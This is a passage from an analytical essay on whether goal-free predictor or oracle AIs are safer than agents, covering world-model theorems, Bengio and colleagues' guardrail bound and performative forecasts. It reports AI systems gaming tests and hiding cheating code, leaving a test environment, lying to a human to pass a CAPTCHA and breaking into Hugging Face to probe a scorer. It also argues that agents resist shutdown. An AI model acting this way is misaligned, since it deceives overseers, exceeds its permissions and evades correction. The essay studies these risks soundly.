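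The argument is that a system able to finish a long project despite obstacles behaves much as if it wanted the result, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is similarly steering the board towards checkmate. On this view, skill at long projects and goal-directedness are nearly the same thing, so nobody should expect to build the first without the second.

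The argument becomes more worrying if a system ends up with a goal its developers did not intend. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later they invented contraception. A system trained to find drugs might likewise come to pursue something that only coincided with success during training. By then it would be very good at getting round obstacles, and people trying to switch it off would be an obstacle to its goal.

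Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give some evidence for this in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected, and users reported that it hid some of this code. OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and told him it had a vision impairment. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies are trying to build agents in any case, because customers and investors want them.

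These examples support the claim that training a system to get results can produce initiative that nobody asked for. However, all three systems had a task to complete and some means of acting. None was a predictor trained only to give accurate probabilities, so the examples are weak evidence about whether that kind of training has the same effect.

The argument from long projects also depends on one system having to deal with every obstacle. In the drug company, the chemists can deal with the contaminated freezer. A scaffolded predictor is persistent in a limited way, since the program around it can keep testing compounds until one works. That loop can run for years without treating anybody as an obstacle, because it can only test another compound. The limit also makes the system less capable, as it did for A-Lab, whose program could not regrind and reheat a product.

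The engineers could remove the limit by having the program send the predictor the question "What should we do next to get a drug?" and carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking such questions would turn a predictor into an agent. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would have a goal, a planner and the means to act. The argument from long projects is therefore strong against software that can carry out any answer the predictor gives, but much weaker against software limited to a short list of permitted steps.

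### Inventive plans and the search for information

Bostrom worries that creative planning can itself be dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, he describes a program that researchers asked to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without using a capacitor. The program's design worked by acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to forbid. A program looking for the cheapest way to rid a region of a parasite might similarly suggest killing every animal that carries it.

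This part of premise 4 is hard to dispute. A search wide enough to find cures that people would not think of will also find harmful plans that they would not think to exclude. But a plan the system displays harms nobody until someone carries it out, and people can reject one they recognize as harmful, such as killing all the cattle. This protects them less when they can't tell what a plan would do, as in Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence whose protein nobody can check by reasoning.

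Another argument for the premise is that information and resources help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues list aims that an agent is likely to adopt whatever else it is trying to do, including staying in operation, improving itself, and gaining knowledge and control of its surroundings. For example, an agent rewarded for finding drugs would have reason to acquire more robots and computers, and to prevent anyone from switching it off before it had finished.

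Seeking only knowledge can still lead to harm. If the question is how a parasite affects people, the experiment with the highest expected information gain may be to infect some of them. Chemists who saw that experiment at the top of a list of suggestions would skip it. An agent that chose and ran its own experiments by expected information gain would need another rule to stop it from infecting people.

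Something like this has already happened, though on computers rather than in a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

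If METR is right, the agents did harm while trying to find something out. This is good evidence for premise 4 in the case of agents that choose how they get information. It is much weaker evidence about advisers, because an adviser trying to learn how the scorer worked could only have suggested the break-in, and somebody else would have had to agree to it.

### What a capable agent has to know

Knowledge is the one ability that oracles and agents must share, according to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have a world model. It defines a world model as the probability that each action leads to each result in each situation. The theorem rules out some researchers' hope of building such agents without a world model, by training them to react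 well instead of to predict.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it falls short. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

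√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate comes from giving the agent choices. Suppose a laboratory robot can apply a treatment that kills a parasite with probability 0.3, and an observer doesn't know this number. She gives the robot the goal of killing either at most 20 parasites in 100 attempts or more than 20. It has to commit to one option with its first move. A competent robot will choose "more than 20", since it can expect about 30 deaths. If she raises the dividing line to 40, it will choose "at most 40". By finding where it switches, she learns that the probability is about 0.3 without treating any parasites.

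If the robot is as good as possible at its goals, the formula limits her error to about 0.065 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0065 for goals of 10,001 steps. If the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit for 101 steps is still about 0.09. She can learn so much from long goals because the agent could not do well at them without knowing the probabilities.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, to kill a parasite right away, an agent needs to know which treatment is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

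They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments the agent can't fully see, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to build a model.

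The converse, that anything with a good world model must be an agent, matters more for premise 4, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it. Richens and colleagues describe planning as combining a world model with a goal to get a course of action, and they describe passive oracles as essentially world models. On this description, an oracle can have the knowledge needed for planning without having a goal.

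However, they point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good actions for any well-defined goal, without further contact with the environment. Adding a goal and a search program to an oracle with such a model would produce the planning part of an agent. A short program could query the oracle for how likely each available action is to bring about some outcome, and then take the most promising one. An oracle's safety therefore has to come from having no goal and no means to pursue one, since it may already have the knowledge that a dangerous agent would need.

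The same work suggests that reaching goals and doing science are somewhat different abilities. Suppose a parasite's enzyme shuts down at the same moment as the parasite dies. An agent can choose the best of its usual treatments without knowing which event causes the other, because it only needs to know what each treatment leads to. It would need to know the cause if its environment changed, for instance if somebody blocked the enzyme in a new way. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent may be able to do a good deal of harm without the causal explanation that a scientist usually wants.

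### Predicting agents without being one

The main argument against premise 4 is that a system can understand goals without having any. A detective can predict what a thief will steal and which lies he will tell afterwards without wanting to steal anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can build a predictor that understands goals without sharing them.

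Bengio and colleagues think ordinary language models fall short of this partly because they learn to imitate people. A model trained to continue a text by someone who is afraid of dying learns to write as that person would. Their proposed predictor would be given the statement "X" as "this author wrote X on this date", and would have to estimate separately whether X is true. An author's goals would then be facts for the predictor to explain, instead of a style for it to copy. Bengio and colleagues would also use consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the system's deployed answers.

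Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so they try to limit the probability of this. They start with a harmful event, H, which the designers have to specify. A guardrail asks the predictor how much each answer would raise the odds of H, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of H by more than a set amount. To do that, it would usually have to underestimate the risk of many answers. The theorem is

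P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors' internal settings are random. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

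For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common among predictors with similar scores, then the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the limit would be 1, so the theorem would not rule out any probability.

The proof is short. By definition, no band can have a dangerous fraction above C_bad × R_shell after training, so the overall probability, which is an average over the bands, can't exceed that bound either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

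They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to pass 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that are dangerous would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

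A neural network's answers are very unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all of them. A predictor that had learned that slow manipulation is harmless might pass all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors had learned it, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%. R_shell is tiny only if single mistakes with such wide effects are extremely rare.

The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing H, so it gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage. It could still favour them by accident if the properties that make a predictor easy to train also tend to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state the limit on C_bad as a requirement, and suggest checking for problems by testing whether measurements available during training can identify predictors that behave like dangerous ones.

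Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could show that an estimate of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not show that the estimate is right. Drawing predictors at random would also help little, because the important bands are those with good scores, and almost no random network predicts well.

Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt the limit on C_bad. They expect that, with enough computing power, the predictor will approach the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give from the same data. If the guardrail would be safe with those probabilities, it would also be safe with the trained predictor in the limit. The result doesn't cover a predictor whose training stopped earlier, and it still assumes that many individually acceptable answers can't add up to an unacceptable risk.

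Both results define danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, which may not reveal every hazard. The limits of observation therefore affect an oracle's safety as well as its ability to make discoveries. If the records can't show whether a drug kills a parasite, they may not show whether it damages a patient's liver either. An honest predictor would report its uncertainty, and a cautious guardrail would withhold the advice. That would be safe, but the company would still have to run an experiment to find out what the drug does.

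The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't provide a working counterexample to premise 4. It gives good reasons to think that a system can predict goals without having them, and weaker reasons to think that developers can count on getting such a system. Its theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden aims, not honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

### Harm from a system that only answers

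Misuse is the simplest way that a system which cannot run experiments could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of a user who asks a Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon, improve an explosive or write propaganda aimed at particular voters. The user supplies the goal and the means of acting, so the system needs only knowledge and some planning. It doesn't need a hidden aim, and more accurate answers can do more harm.

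A guardrail could refuse such questions, but only while the people who control the system leave it on. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures can't solve this problem alone, and that laws and international agreements are also needed. Misuse counts against premise 4, because an oracle has the dangerous ability too, not just a system that can run experiments. But this doesn't help supporters of oracles, because a very capable oracle may be unsafe even if premise 4 is false.

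An oracle can also change the world through honest answers that nobody misuses. Computer scientists call a forecast *performative* if it affects the event it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle says 0.9, money arrives, everyone works hard and the company has a 90% chance. If it says 0.1, investors stay away and the chance falls to 10%. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously. All three answers satisfy

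P(success | the oracle answers p) = p

so accuracy alone does not tell the oracle which one to give. Whichever it chooses, it helps to decide what happens to the company.

This matters most if developers train the oracle on how its forecasts turn out. Under logarithmic loss, a correct forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, while a correct forecast of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.72 bits. Training would therefore favour 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.8, regardless of the founder's interests. If the oracle could make failure certain by forecasting it with certainty, that forecast would have no penalty. The oracle could therefore learn to make the world easier to predict without running an experiment.

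Consequence-invariant training removes that reward, but something still has to choose between the answers. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each possible answer, and separate software chooses one by written rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Another proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since the founder asked intending to read the answer.

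Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose. Suppose the founder would have a 30% chance if the oracle stayed silent. A report of 30% would discourage some investors and lower her chance a little, a report of the new figure would lower it again, and so on down to 10%. Under some assumptions about how people react, the oracle would report the range from 10% to 30%. The answer still affects the company, but the oracle has not chosen among several possible futures for it.

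Performative forecasts can do lasting damage in research when nobody runs an experiment. Suppose an oracle tells the drug company that a compound has a 2% chance of reaching patients. The company drops the compound, so it never reaches patients, and the forecast looks right. If the compound would have worked, nobody will find out. Testing a few of the compounds the oracle rejects would reveal such mistakes.

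### Whether a hostile AI would need experiments too

If reading and thinking are not enough to find a cure, they are not enough to invent a weapon either. A hostile AI whose plan depended on new technology would have to test it, and would face the same slow-growing cells, failed reactions and misleading measurements as the drug company. So anyone who uses premise 1 to argue that oracles are weak should also expect hostile AIs to be slower than in the nanotechnology scenario that Kelly criticised.

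To be consistent, someone who thinks an AI could use existing data to design technology that would destroy us, without running experiments, should also expect an oracle with the same data to be able to design cures. Even the people in "That Alien Message" needed laboratory work to outwit the aliens.

Richens and colleagues provide some support for this symmetry. They conclude that an agent can be sure of succeeding at long tasks only where it can learn an accurate model of its surroundings. Elsewhere it will have to learn as it goes, at the speed the environment responds, whatever its goals are. The need for experiments would give people some protection, because experiments take time and materials, and somebody may notice them.

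But the symmetry applies only to plans that need new technology, and many harmful plans don't. Hacking, persuasion and existing weapons might be enough. Bengio and colleagues observe that the head of an organisation could now do their whole job remotely, and that an AI could pay people or companies to carry out tasks for it. Hacking experiments are also much faster than biology experiments because a computer responds at once, and a failed attempt uses almost no resources.

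Even when a technology is new, using it to harm people may take fewer experiments than using it to help them. A compound that kills both the parasite and the patient is useless as a drug but would still work as a poison. A company has to test a drug on thousands of people to find out whether it is safe, and a poisoner can skip that stage. If finding the compound takes 100 experiments and making it safe takes another 1,000, a hostile system could stop after the first 100.

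The protection also weakens if people have already given the system a laboratory. An experimenting agent with a hidden aim could learn much of what it needed from its assigned work, since a test of how a compound damages cells is useful to both doctors and poisoners. An adviser with the same aim would have to persuade chemists to run each test, though they might not realise why it wanted the results.
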